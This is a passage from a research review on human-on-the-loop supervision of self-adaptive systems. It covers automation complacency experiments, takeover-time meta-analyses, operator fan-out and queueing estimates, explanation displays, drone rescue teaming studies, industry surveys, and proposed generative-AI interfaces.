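In this research, complacency means monitoring automation too little to catch its failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

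The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the routine's misses than the others. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

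This supports Bainbridge's conclusion but suggests a different cause. She worried about people with too little to watch, whereas the people who missed failures here had other things to do. They probably shifted their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, which is sensible as long as the automation misses nothing. The result is a problem for self-adaptive systems because engineers want them to behave steadily. Deliberately making the system less reliable is not a solution either, since Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that failed more often than it had to.

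The two experiments also suggest that catching a failure and being ready to take over are separate abilities. Endsley and Kiris's participants lost awareness even though they had no second task to distract them. An operator could therefore notice that drone 4's route is wrong but have little idea which route would be better.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found complacency in experts as well as novices, which simple practice did not cure. They reached similar conclusions about automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the aid has not flagged it. It affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. Knowing about the bias evidently doesn't remove it, which is a concern for anyone who relies on the EU AI Act's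 requirement that overseers stay aware of it.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They wanted to know whether more automation improves performance in normal operation but worsens it when the automation breaks down. They called this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

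Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by results, counting conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

| What the experiments measured | Average tau with more automation |
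|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | −0.24 |

More automation was therefore associated with better routine performance and worse recovery. The finding on awareness barely reached statistical significance, and the finding on workload narrowly missed it. The method also does not account for the size of each effect, so a statistically significant one-second delay counts as much as a one-minute delay.

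The pattern looked much stronger in the six experiments where automation moved from helping people understand a situation to choosing an action for them, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Self-adaptive systems with a MAPE-K loop are on the risky side of this boundary because they plan and execute as well as monitor and analyse.

The −0.90 deserves less confidence than its size suggests. Based on the results for individual experiments, only two of the six appear to have measured recovery after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey and Onnasch's own group in Berlin. One was reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), which describes earlier results as somewhat mixed. The overall figure of −0.34 is weaker, but it is safer to rely on because it comes from nine experiments.

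Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex work. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should develop principles by observing real settings. The sample gives their objection some support, since most of the 18 experiments used students and only three used experts. In 2020 Jamieson and Skraaning published an experiment with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator, and the predicted trade-off did not appear. That result makes it risky to apply the average to a particular control room, though it doesn't refute the average.

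More recent findings on cars are also mixed. At the start of their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies found that partly automated driving leaves drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

### Failures on a laboratory timetable

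Experimenters need failures to happen during the session, so they use automation that fails often. In the 1993 complacency experiment, even the more reliable routine missed about one malfunction in eight, a rate no company would accept in a managing system for its drones.

If instead one adaptation in 1,000 were bad and the operator saw a proposal every 20 seconds, an experimenter would need about 167 hours per participant, or nearly 21 eight-hour shifts, to observe responses to 30 bad adaptations. Nobody runs that experiment because it would take too long.

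Frequent failures probably keep participants more alert than real supervisors, so the experiments may understate how much real supervisors miss. But the participants are students with little experience of the task and nothing at stake, which could make them perform worse than professionals. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Two-hour simulator sessions are also too short to show skills fading over months, so these experiments leave Bainbridge's claim about lost skill mostly untested.

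Another limitation is that the experimenter usually decides the right answer in advance, so an operator who departs from it is wrong by definition. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), an essay that takes up Bainbridge's theme, argues that engineers treat the variability of human performance as a liability even though their own solutions depend on it. The drone operator who vetoes a sensible-looking route because a farmer saw a light is an example of this useful variability. Few of these experiments give participants information that the system lacks, so they are better at measuring what supervisors miss than what they contribute.

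### Consent against exception

Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper compared in-the-loop and on-the-loop control in an experiment published in 2002. Twelve people each supervised one, two and four simulated uncrewed aircraft searching for targets. They worked manually, by consent (in the loop) and by exception (on the loop). The automation's suggestions were always correct for half of the participants, and 5% were wrong for the other half. None of the participants knew beforehand which group they were in.

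The researchers measured how efficiently people completed the mission and how many of the wrong suggestions they caught. They also collected ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust. People performed clearly better under management by consent than under either manual control or management by exception. No arrangement consistently had the best ratings, because the effect of each depended on the number of aircraft and the reliability of the suggestions.

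It is a little surprising that consent did better, since every request for approval takes time. One plausible reason is that a person who has to approve a suggestion must at least look at it, whereas under management by exception she can ignore it without immediate consequences. But only six people saw a wrong suggestion, and nobody supervised more than four aircraft. People may also start approving automatically after weeks of similar requests, which a short experiment would not show. A later section covers approval fatigue in systems that companies use. For a designer choosing between the two arrangements, a larger replication with experienced operators would be more useful than another general study of automation.

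### How quickly people take over

The largest body of data on intervention times comes from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined data from 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and only five used a real car. Take-over time runs from when the car asks the driver to take over or a hazard appears until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

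The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so people evidently use some of the time they have. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the deadline | +1.35 seconds |
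| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Any request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| An alert by sound, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 seconds |

The rows on closed eyes and sound are each based on five or fewer studies. The effect of practice matters more for interpreting laboratory results, because averaging over several takeovers understates how long people take on their first, which may be the only one an operator of a reliable system ever faces.

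An average is also a poor basis for a deadline. Times varied more between people in conditions with longer averages, and Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could take much longer than the mean. In the experiments that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was about 12% higher. If individual times follow a log-normal curve (a common shape for reaction times) with that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, roughly two drivers in five would take longer than the mean, and roughly one in 100 would take longer than seven seconds.

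These results don't show that drivers responded correctly, because the meta-analysis measured takeover time but not takeover quality, as Martens and Zhang acknowledge. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, nevertheless cites it as finding that longer time budgets improve takeovers. An earlier summary of 11 studies, which Zhang and colleagues cite, better supports that claim. It considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Another review they cite suggested that ten seconds would be adequate.

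These driving times are best read as a lower limit for drone 4's operator, so her 20-second veto window may be less generous than it looks. A driver who looks up sees a road and already knows what the pedals do, while the operator has to work out which drone is turning, why, and whether she has information that the program lacks. The driving times also suggest that her delay should depend on what she was doing and how long she thought she had, rather than being fixed as it was in the sensor-network model.

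### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers in robotics use a simple formula, called fan-out, for the number of machines that one person can handle:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can handle. If each drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs the operator for 20, the operator has time to deal with six others while one flies alone, so the fan-out is 120 / 20 + 1 = 7.

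This works only if the drones take turns perfectly. If both times vary randomly around the same averages (following an exponential distribution) and she handles requests in the order they arrive, a standard queueing calculation gives these waits.

| Drones | Average wait before she responds | Requests that wait more than 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 seconds | 5% |
| 4 | 11 seconds | 20% |
| 6 | 23 seconds | 39% |
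| 7 | 32 seconds | 50% |

With seven drones, she has no spare time according to the formula. In the queueing model, she is idle nearly a fifth of the time, yet half the requests still wait longer than 20 seconds because they arrive in clusters.

If she were in the loop, these waits would delay the drones, and her screen would show a growing list of requests. If she were on the loop with a 20-second veto window, the seven drones would keep working and no backlog would appear on her screen, but about half of their decisions would go unsupervised.

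People also cannot switch instantly from one drone to another. Wang and Pinto describe a well-known laboratory effect in which responding to one signal briefly impairs the response to the next. The impairment usually lasts less than a second, so it explains little of the delay here. Remembering what a drone was doing takes much longer. If the operator needs ten seconds to catch up before each 20-second interaction, the interaction effectively takes 30 seconds and the fan-out falls from 7 to 5. If she needs 20 seconds, it falls to 4.

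Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added these delays to the fan-out formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), counting time spent waiting within an interaction, time in the queue and time lost because the operator had lost situation awareness. In their simulation, predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, mainly because of lost awareness. It fell by 36% even under management by exception, which should reduce queues. If the formula had originally predicted that an operator could handle seven drones, these reductions would leave about two, or about four under management by exception.

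Even a corrected fan-out measures only how many machines a person can keep running. It doesn't count the bad decisions she lets through, so a company that uses this formula to set the size of its fleet could have an operator who keeps many machines running but catches almost none of their bad decisions.

### Displays that show the system's reasoning

If catching up is the main difficulty for supervisors, a display that shows what the system is doing and why could make it easier. Human-factors researchers call this transparency, and they tested it for years before language models could write explanations. Their displays typically used text, icons or diagrams that the designers had prepared.

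Joseph Mercado and colleagues published one of the better-known experiments in 2016. Thirty people played the operator of a group of uncrewed vehicles while a software agent offered two plans for each mission and recommended one. The recommended plan was not always the better one. The most basic display showed only the plans. A second added the agent's reasons, and a third also added its predictions and how uncertain they were. With more transparent displays, people were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. They did not take longer to decide, and their workload did not increase.

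They also trusted the agent more, and they rejected more of the bad recommendations. Together, these results are much better evidence of calibrated trust than a higher trust rating alone, which would be worrying because it could mean that people had become easier to persuade. Garlan's study of robot routes, described in the previous section, gave similar evidence for explanations built from a fixed template.

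Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir systematically reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in a paper first published in 2022. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload, both when people responded to an agent's proposals and when they supervised it. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display. Printing a reason next to the drone on an operator's map may therefore not have the same effect as listing reasons in a window she has to open separately.

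These findings are encouraging for explanations in general, but they transfer only partly to an operator on the loop. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, people had to choose between two plans every time, so they had a reason to read what the agent showed them. An operator on the loop can let the system act without reading anything. Bainbridge likewise argued about the screens of her day that operators will not watch a display if the computer behind it rarely fails.

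## User studies and surveys of self-adaptive systems

Most participants in the laboratory experiments used the system they supervised only during the experiment. Researchers who build self-adaptive systems have also worked with emergency responders, software engineers and other professionals, who know the job far better than a student does after two hours at a simulator. But these studies mostly record what the professionals did with a prototype or said they wanted, and hardly any measure how many bad adaptations a supervisor stopped.

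### Drones that work with a rescue team

Jane Cleland-Huang's group at the University of Notre Dame develops Drone Response, a system in which several drones work alongside emergency crews to search for people in danger, such as drowning victims. Each drone runs its own MAPE-K loop, and the ground station adapts the mission as a whole. In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual loop models the system and its goals but includes hardly anything about the people around it. They extend each step so that people and drones can work as partners.

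| Part of the loop | What the teaming version adds |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects the crew's goals, instructions, workload and response times |
| Analyse | Shows the crew live views of what the drones are doing and intend to do, and why they made past decisions |
| Plan | Lets the crew change the plan or take over a task, and adjusts the alerts if the crew's responses slow down |
| Execute | Divides the work between drones and people |
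| Shared knowledge | Models the information that people and drones need from each other |

The views have to be live because a snapshot can be out of date within seconds, before a person has finished thinking about it.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues compare teaming with the other arrangements through the example of a drone that can deliver a flotation device to a drowning person. An operator on the loop could cancel a delivery that the drone had started by itself. In a team, the human and the drone decide together whether to make the delivery. This could matter if a rescue boat is about to reach the victim, because dropping a flotation device there could get in the way.

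A joint decision still needs a default for when the human doesn't answer. The flotation example has none, but another part of the design does. When a drone's camera software detects a possible victim, it estimates how likely the object is to be a person and how reliable that estimate is, given image noise and any mismatch with its training data. If reliability is low, the drone asks a human to confirm or reject the sighting from the video. If nobody replies within the waiting period, the system logs the missing response and the drone decides for itself. Because the drone can decide without a reply, this is human-on-the-loop control, even though the drone first asks for help.

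The design also addresses the problem that drone 4's operator had a button that still worked after it had stopped being useful. Drone Response's interface enables only the controls that a person can feasibly use at that moment. For example, it does not offer a video view from a drone flying home with its cameras off to save power. The same method could disable the command to send drone 4 back to the ridge once its battery was too low.

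Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe another problem, which they call a tug-of-war. Suppose a drone is filming a riverbank when reflections from the water confuse its sensors and trigger an emergency landing. An operator orders it to climb, but once the drone's own program takes over again, it returns to the river and the cycle repeats. The machine often prevails because it acts faster. In the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, flight software pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. The proposed remedy for drones is to detect the cycle and restrict the drone's autonomy until the human restores it. That seems a minimum requirement for any system with a human on the loop, because a veto has little effect if the system can undo it on the next pass of the loop.

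All of this is a design with worked examples from the group's own system. A journal version, *Human–machine Teaming with Small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (2024), applies it in simulated and physical settings. This shows that engineers can build and connect the extra models, but a test with people is needed to find out whether crews make better decisions with them.

### What emergency responders added

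The group designed its interface with emergency-response experts. *The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships* (2020), by Ankit Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and their co-authors, describes giving these experts cards about design mistakes that damage situation awareness. Six cards covered common mistakes, and three covered new ones that the researchers considered important for drones. The cards let the experts criticise a proposed screen in some detail instead of only listing features they would like.

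The main result was a display design that the researchers suggest others could reuse. Co-design studies are good at finding information that a crew has and a drone lacks. For instance, a responder may have heard that the victim is wearing a red sweater, which Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest passing on to the drone's vision software. Such studies are less good at showing that the finished display works, because people who helped design it already know where everything is. People who weren't involved in the design should test it.

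A related project looked for ways in which supervision itself could cause accidents. In *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems* (2021), Michael Vierhauser, Cleland-Huang and their co-authors drew hazard trees, diagrams that start from a dangerous outcome and branch into its possible causes. They then marked the points where a person interacts with a drone, and listed what could go wrong at each point and how a designer might prevent it. Cleland-Huang and colleagues mention several problems of this kind:

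- the operator makes a plan from data that is already out of date;
- she intervenes after the drone has completed the action;
- she has too much information on the screen to take it in;
- she and the drone keep reversing each other's decisions.

The researchers compared their trees with recent drone incidents and had six domain experts use them to find hazards in new scenarios. They concluded that the trees covered a wide variety of uses and helped people think about safety. That is useful when writing requirements, but the trees don't include frequencies, so a designer cannot use them to estimate how often stale data ruins a mission. Six experts are also too few to show that the trees include nearly all hazards.

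### Explaining what a swarm is doing

Drone Response explains its adaptations with templates. When a drone adapts, it records the event, its response and the reason, and the ground station puts these into a prepared sentence. In mist, for example, a drone might report that it has descended by eight metres because visibility is limited. Like the templates in Garlan's study of robot routes, these should give faithful explanations, as long as the programmers labelled each rule correctly.

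In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested ways of presenting explanations. They ran several user studies with both inexperienced and expert drone operators, and examined how interface design affected situational awareness. They investigated the problem that a detailed explanation can help someone understand one drone, but explanations that detailed for a whole swarm can be too much to read.

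In the earlier example of six drones, if each drone adapts every two minutes and each explanation takes five seconds to read, the operator spends a quarter of her time reading explanations. With 12 drones, she spends half. She would probably start to skip some, and she could not know in advance which ones were safe to skip.

The system therefore ranks its messages. Essential alerts always appear, while the others have priorities from one to five and appear only if there is room. The crew and the software can both change these rules during a mission. The weakness is that somebody has to decide beforehand which events matter, and drone 4's turn away from the farmer's light would probably get a low priority.

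### When the system has learned its own rules

A template works only if the program has an explicit reason that it can report. In online reinforcement learning, the system learns while it runs by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward, so nobody writes rules such as "in mist, descend". The result is often a neural network, and the person maintaining it can't tell from its millions of numbers why it acts as it does. If the system behaves strangely, an engineer has to work out whether it needs more training or was rewarded for the wrong thing.

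Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, tested XRL-DINE, a tool that uses charts to show why a system made certain decisions at important moments. They assessed how well 54 software engineers from universities and industry performed different tasks with the tool, and how useful and easy to use the engineers found it.

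The scores on the tasks are the better evidence, because engineers may like a tool without being able to find errors with it. Even so, the scores are evidence about debugging, not supervision. An engineer who is looking for a fault already suspects that there is one and can take her time, while an operator on the loop has to notice the problem first. (Metzger's institute, paluno, has also developed a chatbot that explains such decisions, which belongs with the later tests of language models.)

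*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that produces counterfactual explanations, and evaluates it technically, without users. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar situation in which the system would have acted differently. For example, the system would not have sent bikes to a station if that station had started with five more.

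They tried four methods on a simulated bike-sharing network with five stations, modelled on New York's. A learning program moves up to ten bikes at a time between stations, and receives this reward after each move:

reward = −100 × bikes short − 0.01 × bikes moved

One missing bike therefore counts as much as moving 10,000 bikes. The program receives 38 readings, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station. Gajcin and colleagues used each method to explain 100 decisions, and all four succeeded 99% of the time. The table's last column shows the share of readings that changed, multiplied by 38.

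| Method | Time per explanation | Situations that are possible | Readings changed, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under a millisecond | 82% | About 26 |
| RACCER-HTS | 191 seconds | 100% | About 12 |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% | About 22 |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% | About 23 |

The fast method needs around 16 hours of training. It then generates a situation directly, without checking that the readings are consistent, so it may describe a station that holds more bikes than it has room for. The slower methods search through situations that the simulated system can reach.

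None of the four methods would be much help to an operator with a 20-second veto window. Only the fast method would finish in time, and nearly one in five of its explanations describes something that could not happen. Even the method that changes the fewest readings changes about 12, and few people could use an explanation that involves so many changes. The slow methods look more suitable for an engineer reviewing past decisions.

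The way Gajcin and colleagues chose which decisions to explain is perhaps more useful for supervision. They selected the 100 from 306 recorded situations because the gap between the best and the worst action was large. A supervisor who received explanations only for such decisions would read about two-thirds fewer. But the system presumably estimates that gap from what it has learned, so this selection, like the cost-benefit rule for explanations, can miss important decisions when what the system has learned is wrong.

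Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not show how useful the explanations are to end users, and they recommend user studies as the next step. This is common in the field. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* reviewed 105 publications on systems that explain themselves, selected from an initial 507. Most of the approaches were still conceptual, with few practical implementations, and the review found no standard way to evaluate them. Researchers therefore cannot easily compare a template-based explanation for drones with a counterfactual explanation about bikes, even when both have been tested with people.

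### What engineers report from industry

Surveys can cover many more systems than a user study can. *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, by Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), is the largest on this subject. Between November 2020 and July 2022, they invited 355 practitioners in 21 countries, and 184 completed the questionnaire. Of these, 100 said they had worked with concrete self-adaptive systems and described them.

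Most of the systems were routine. Automatic scaling, such as renting more servers when traffic rises, came up 33 times and automatic tuning 28 times. Twenty-two participants described systems that only monitored and analysed. Weyns and colleagues suggest that people may carry out the remaining steps in these cases, which would put those people in the loop.

When asked about benefits, 18 practitioners mentioned support for engineers, including less work for human operators. Others praised systems that recover or scale without manual intervention. Companies evidently adopt self-adaptation partly so that fewer people have to monitor their systems, which makes them unlikely to pay someone to watch closely afterwards.

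One of the survey's two questions directly about supervision asked about "the degree of automation of the majority of the self-adaptive solutions" in the participant's organisation. Participants could choose semi-automated, fully automated, or a mixture of the two, or give a free answer. They could reasonably choose "fully automated" for a system that acts alone, whether or not an operator watches it, so the replies cannot show how common human-on-the-loop control is.

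The other question was "How do you ensure that you can trust the self-adaptive solutions you build?", with extensive testing and human supervision given as examples. The examples reminded respondents of supervision, so the number who mentioned it is probably too high. The question also concerns the trust of the people who build the system. An engineer may trust the software because she wrote its tests, whereas an operator can judge it only by what appears on the screen.

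*Towards Understanding Trust in Self-adaptive Systems* (Van Landuyt, Halász and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work on trust and trustworthiness, and treats the subject as still needing a clear account. The two terms are worth distinguishing in surveys, because trustworthiness is a property of the system, while trust is an attitude towards it.

The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, so the results may not represent industry as a whole. Programmers and project managers each made up over 40% of participants (people could choose several roles), about a third were designers or architects, and fewer were operators. The survey therefore mostly reflects the views of people who build systems, and one person who tested the questionnaire warned that answers might depend on a participant's role.

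### The call for humans on the loop

Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Results of a Survey on the Use of Self-Adaptation in Industry*, reported on the first 113 practitioners surveyed, 62 of whom worked with concrete self-adaptive systems. Twenty participants at a research conference then used comments from these practitioners to write guidelines for the test systems and datasets that researchers share. They worked in three groups for two 90-minute sessions, then met for an hour's joint discussion.

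One required guideline in the resulting paper, *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022), is that shared test systems should facilitate humans on the loop. The paper argues that people who take part in every adaptation become a bottleneck, so they should supervise instead. Supervision is also meant to make the system trustworthy and prevent people from misusing or abandoning it.

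The guideline attributes this view to practitioners, but the published counts of their comments give it little support. Of 66 coded comments about unused opportunities for self-adaptation, one concerns human-machine interaction and ten concern autonomous operation. Of 90 about problems on which practitioners wanted researchers' help, four concern user involvement, seven automation and nine trustworthiness. Neither list has a category for supervision, though the original comments may contain more about it than the labels show. Judging by the counts alone, practitioners wanted trustworthy systems that run by themselves, and the researchers proposed supervision as a way to achieve both.

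It is still a good guideline, because researchers who use a shared test system with no role for an operator will go on publishing results that don't involve one. The bottleneck argument is also sound, as the fan-out calculations showed. It is a reason not to make people approve everything, but it isn't evidence that they will catch mistakes once they no longer have to.

### From in the loop to on the loop

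*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners, held in March and April 2026, in fields that included telecoms, defence, banking and undersea robotics. Nearly all agreed that a human in the loop was the current default, and practitioners widely expected a move to human-on-the-loop oversight. The interviews were about software that people build with generative AI or that contains it, so the system in question was often a coding tool rather than a managing system.

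"Widely" may be an overstatement, since the paper's discussion of this move names only four of the 18 participants as describing it. The clearest description comes from a consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles for energy companies, who wanted humans in the loop at the start and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. He also described a case in which engineers gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In its next trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its kill switch.

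His condition is sensible, but confidence can grow for bad reasons. A long run without visible failures increases confidence whether the supervisor is catching mistakes or nobody is noticing them. It also makes people watch less closely, according to the experiments on complacency.

Other interviewees had less choice because of rules. A bank required a human in the loop for every AI system. A defence architect said that national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions, and that this law, more than any technical limit, prevented a move to on-the-loop control. He expected the rules to change quickly in an active conflict. If he is right, operators would have to learn a new role when they have the least time to do so.

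A less flattering reason for the expected move from in the loop to on the loop may be that companies don't have enough people to check all the AI output. Bosch and colleagues found that, in companies that provide software services, this checking falls to people and is growing faster than their capacity to do it. The banking interviewee also worried that employees who hand over their thinking lose the ability to judge the output. This resembles Bainbridge's claim that supervisors lose their skills, although one person's impression is weak support for it.

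The researchers chose the 18 interviewees for their variety and experience, partly through their own professional contacts, and did not intend them to be representative. The interviews are good evidence that such plans exist and of the reasons people give for them, but they cannot establish what share of companies has them.

### Why practitioners can be wrong about supervision

Stated preferences can show that a crew will ignore a display or that a company will not pay for a second operator, problems that a laboratory study would probably miss. They also have some value as forecasts, because senior engineers who expect to put humans on the loop are in a position to do so.

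Practitioners' survey answers are a poor guide to whether supervision works, even when the practitioners are honest and experienced, because they don't see all of their mistakes. Suppose a system makes 20 bad adaptations in a year and its operator stops eight. Of the 12 she misses, three cause outages that somebody traces back to the adaptations, and nine waste some money or battery power without anyone investigating. From what she can see, she caught eight of 11, or 73%, when she actually caught eight of 20, or 40%.

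An operator's mistaken vetoes are even harder to see. When she stops a good adaptation, usually no one finds out what would have happened, and she may remember the veto as a success. A survey of 1,000 such operators would measure their shared impression more precisely but would not make that impression more accurate.

A better test is to plant known mistakes. Airports test baggage screeners this way, inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Drone Response already runs with simulated drones, so its developers could add false victim sightings or badly chosen routes to practice missions, then count how many the responders reject and how many good decisions they stop. If responders caught 40% of the planted mistakes with one display and 70% with another, a study with about 42 mistakes per display would detect the difference four times out of five, ignoring differences between responders.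 Seven responders would be enough for one display if each saw six planted mistakes, but they would have to be people who did not expect them.

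## Proposed uses of generative AI between operator and system

The explanations in the user studies came from templates and charts that designers had prepared. A template covers only the events its author thought of, and an operator cannot reply to it. A large language model can process and produce ordinary sentences, so in principle it could explain an unforeseen adaptation or turn an operator's remark into a command.

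Li and colleagues propose three uses of generative AI to support humans on the loop: preference acquisition, transparency and collaboration. Most of the research they cite comes from other fields and was not done on self-adaptive systems.

### Where the proposals come from

Li and colleagues searched the titles of papers from 18 conferences on self-adaptive systems, software engineering, AI, human-computer interaction and robotics. They looked for words such as "language model", "GPT" and "diffusion" in papers from 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer (the design behind today's language models), to June 2024. Of the 5,874 papers they found, three came from the conferences on self-adaptive systems, and one of those was the team's own earlier review.

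They discarded 1,401 papers that used the words in another sense or dealt with older kinds of model. Two authors then judged each of the other 4,473 for relevance to MAPE-K or to people on the loop, and a third settled disagreements. They kept 219, less than 4% of the original total. A paper counted as relevant if its method might help a self-adaptive system, so inclusion is not evidence that the method does help. The search missed journals, most preprints and everything published since mid-2024.

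The earlier review, *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Weyns and colleagues, 2024), started from seven existing surveys and kept 179 papers. It has a category called "human-in-the-loop" where the larger review has "human-on-the-loop", which is another reason not to infer much from the label.

### From a remark to a cost

Planning software needs goals and costs in a formal language that few people know. *PlanCollabNL*, by Izquierdo-Badiola, Canal and colleagues, presents a framework that translates a person's request into a problem in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In its example, someone asks a robot to help tidy the kitchen and adds, "I have back pain today". Once the framework has translated the request, an ordinary planner looks for a low-cost way to share the work.

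1. The language model (GPT-3) receives the request, the objects and places in the room, the available tasks and five worked examples. It proposes subgoals, such as a spoon stored in a drawer.
2. Ordinary code deletes any subgoal that mentions an object, place or task the planner doesn't know.
3. The framework asks the model whether each remaining subgoal makes sense and contributes to the request. Cleaning the fridge with a mop fails this check.
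4. The model reads the person's condition and lists the subgoals that she should preferably do or avoid.
5. The framework converts the list into costs. If she should avoid putting away a heavy casserole, the cost of her doing it rises, say from 0 to 100, while the robot's cost stays at 0.
6. The planner gives the casserole to the robot because that plan is cheaper.

If a task should preferably go to the human, the framework by Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues raises the robot's cost for that task instead of lowering the human's, because the planner cannot handle negative costs. The generative model never writes the plan and cannot change the planner's list of possible actions. The researchers report that the plans were correct and executable in most cases.

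However, a cost discourages an action but does not rule it out. If the robot cannot lift the casserole, the planner will still assign it to the person with back pain, because a plan that costs 100 is better than no plan. The framework also treats inability as a cost. In one example, the robot cannot pick up small objects, but this only raises the cost of having it put away a spoon. If the human should avoid the spoon too, the two costs could be equal, and the planner might choose the robot, which cannot do the task.

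Other systems in the review turn sentences into functions that measure how badly a plan violates a constraint, or into hard constraints that a plan must satisfy. Some use personas, which are short descriptions of typical users. One system groups people by what they click on and has a language model update the personas while the service runs. Personas are probably the least useful of these for supervision, because an intervention depends on what a particular operator wants at that moment, and her reason may never have come up before.

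### Conflicting goals

Li and colleagues say that research on preferences still doesn't handle conflicting goals well, even though trade-offs between them are central to self-adaptation. This is difficult in large part because people rarely say how much of one thing they would give up for another.

The sensor-network model, which weighted throughput at 0.8 and saving money at 0.2, shows how much this matters. With at most ten nodes, activating another one is worthwhile if it adds at least 2.5% of the maximum throughput. If the operator types "spend a bit less", she could mean weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which raise the threshold to 4.3%, or 0.5 each, which raise it to 10%, and the generative model might choose either. A better interface would show her which nodes would shut down under each setting, since she can judge that more easily than a weight.

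In *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Kara, Mate and colleagues let language models manage DeltaIoT, a simulated sensor network that has to save energy without losing too many data packets. The best of their autonomous agents lost 6.5% of packets, compared with 11.4% under rules written by experts, but it used about 12% more energy. These measurements alone don't settle which did better, because that depends on how much packet loss matters relative to energy use.

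When several people are involved, their goals can also conflict. *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems* (Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2024) proposes an architecture for handling such conflicts. Its example is a robot that registers patients in an emergency department. Each person controls a Connector, software that represents their values. A Mediator checks the law and negotiates with the hospital's system, and an outside auditor checks the Mediator. A patient could, for instance, give up her place to an elderly person.

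That example is easy because the patient volunteers. If two patients both want to go first, the Mediator needs a rule for choosing between them, and the proposal is a vision paper that includes no test of one. *Negotiation of assignation plans in human-robot team task scheduling* presents a framework in which a robot negotiates with a person over who does what, with tasks, constraints and preferences written in PDDL. Negotiation seems sensible because people often find out what they would give up only when they see an offer.

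### Describing what the system did

In their discussion of transparency, Li and colleagues cover explanations of program code, logs and decision-making software. In one experiment with 32 people, a language model built into a code editor helped participants complete programming tasks more effectively than web searches did. However, an operator wants to know what a program just did, and can't learn this from the code alone because it describes everything the program might do.

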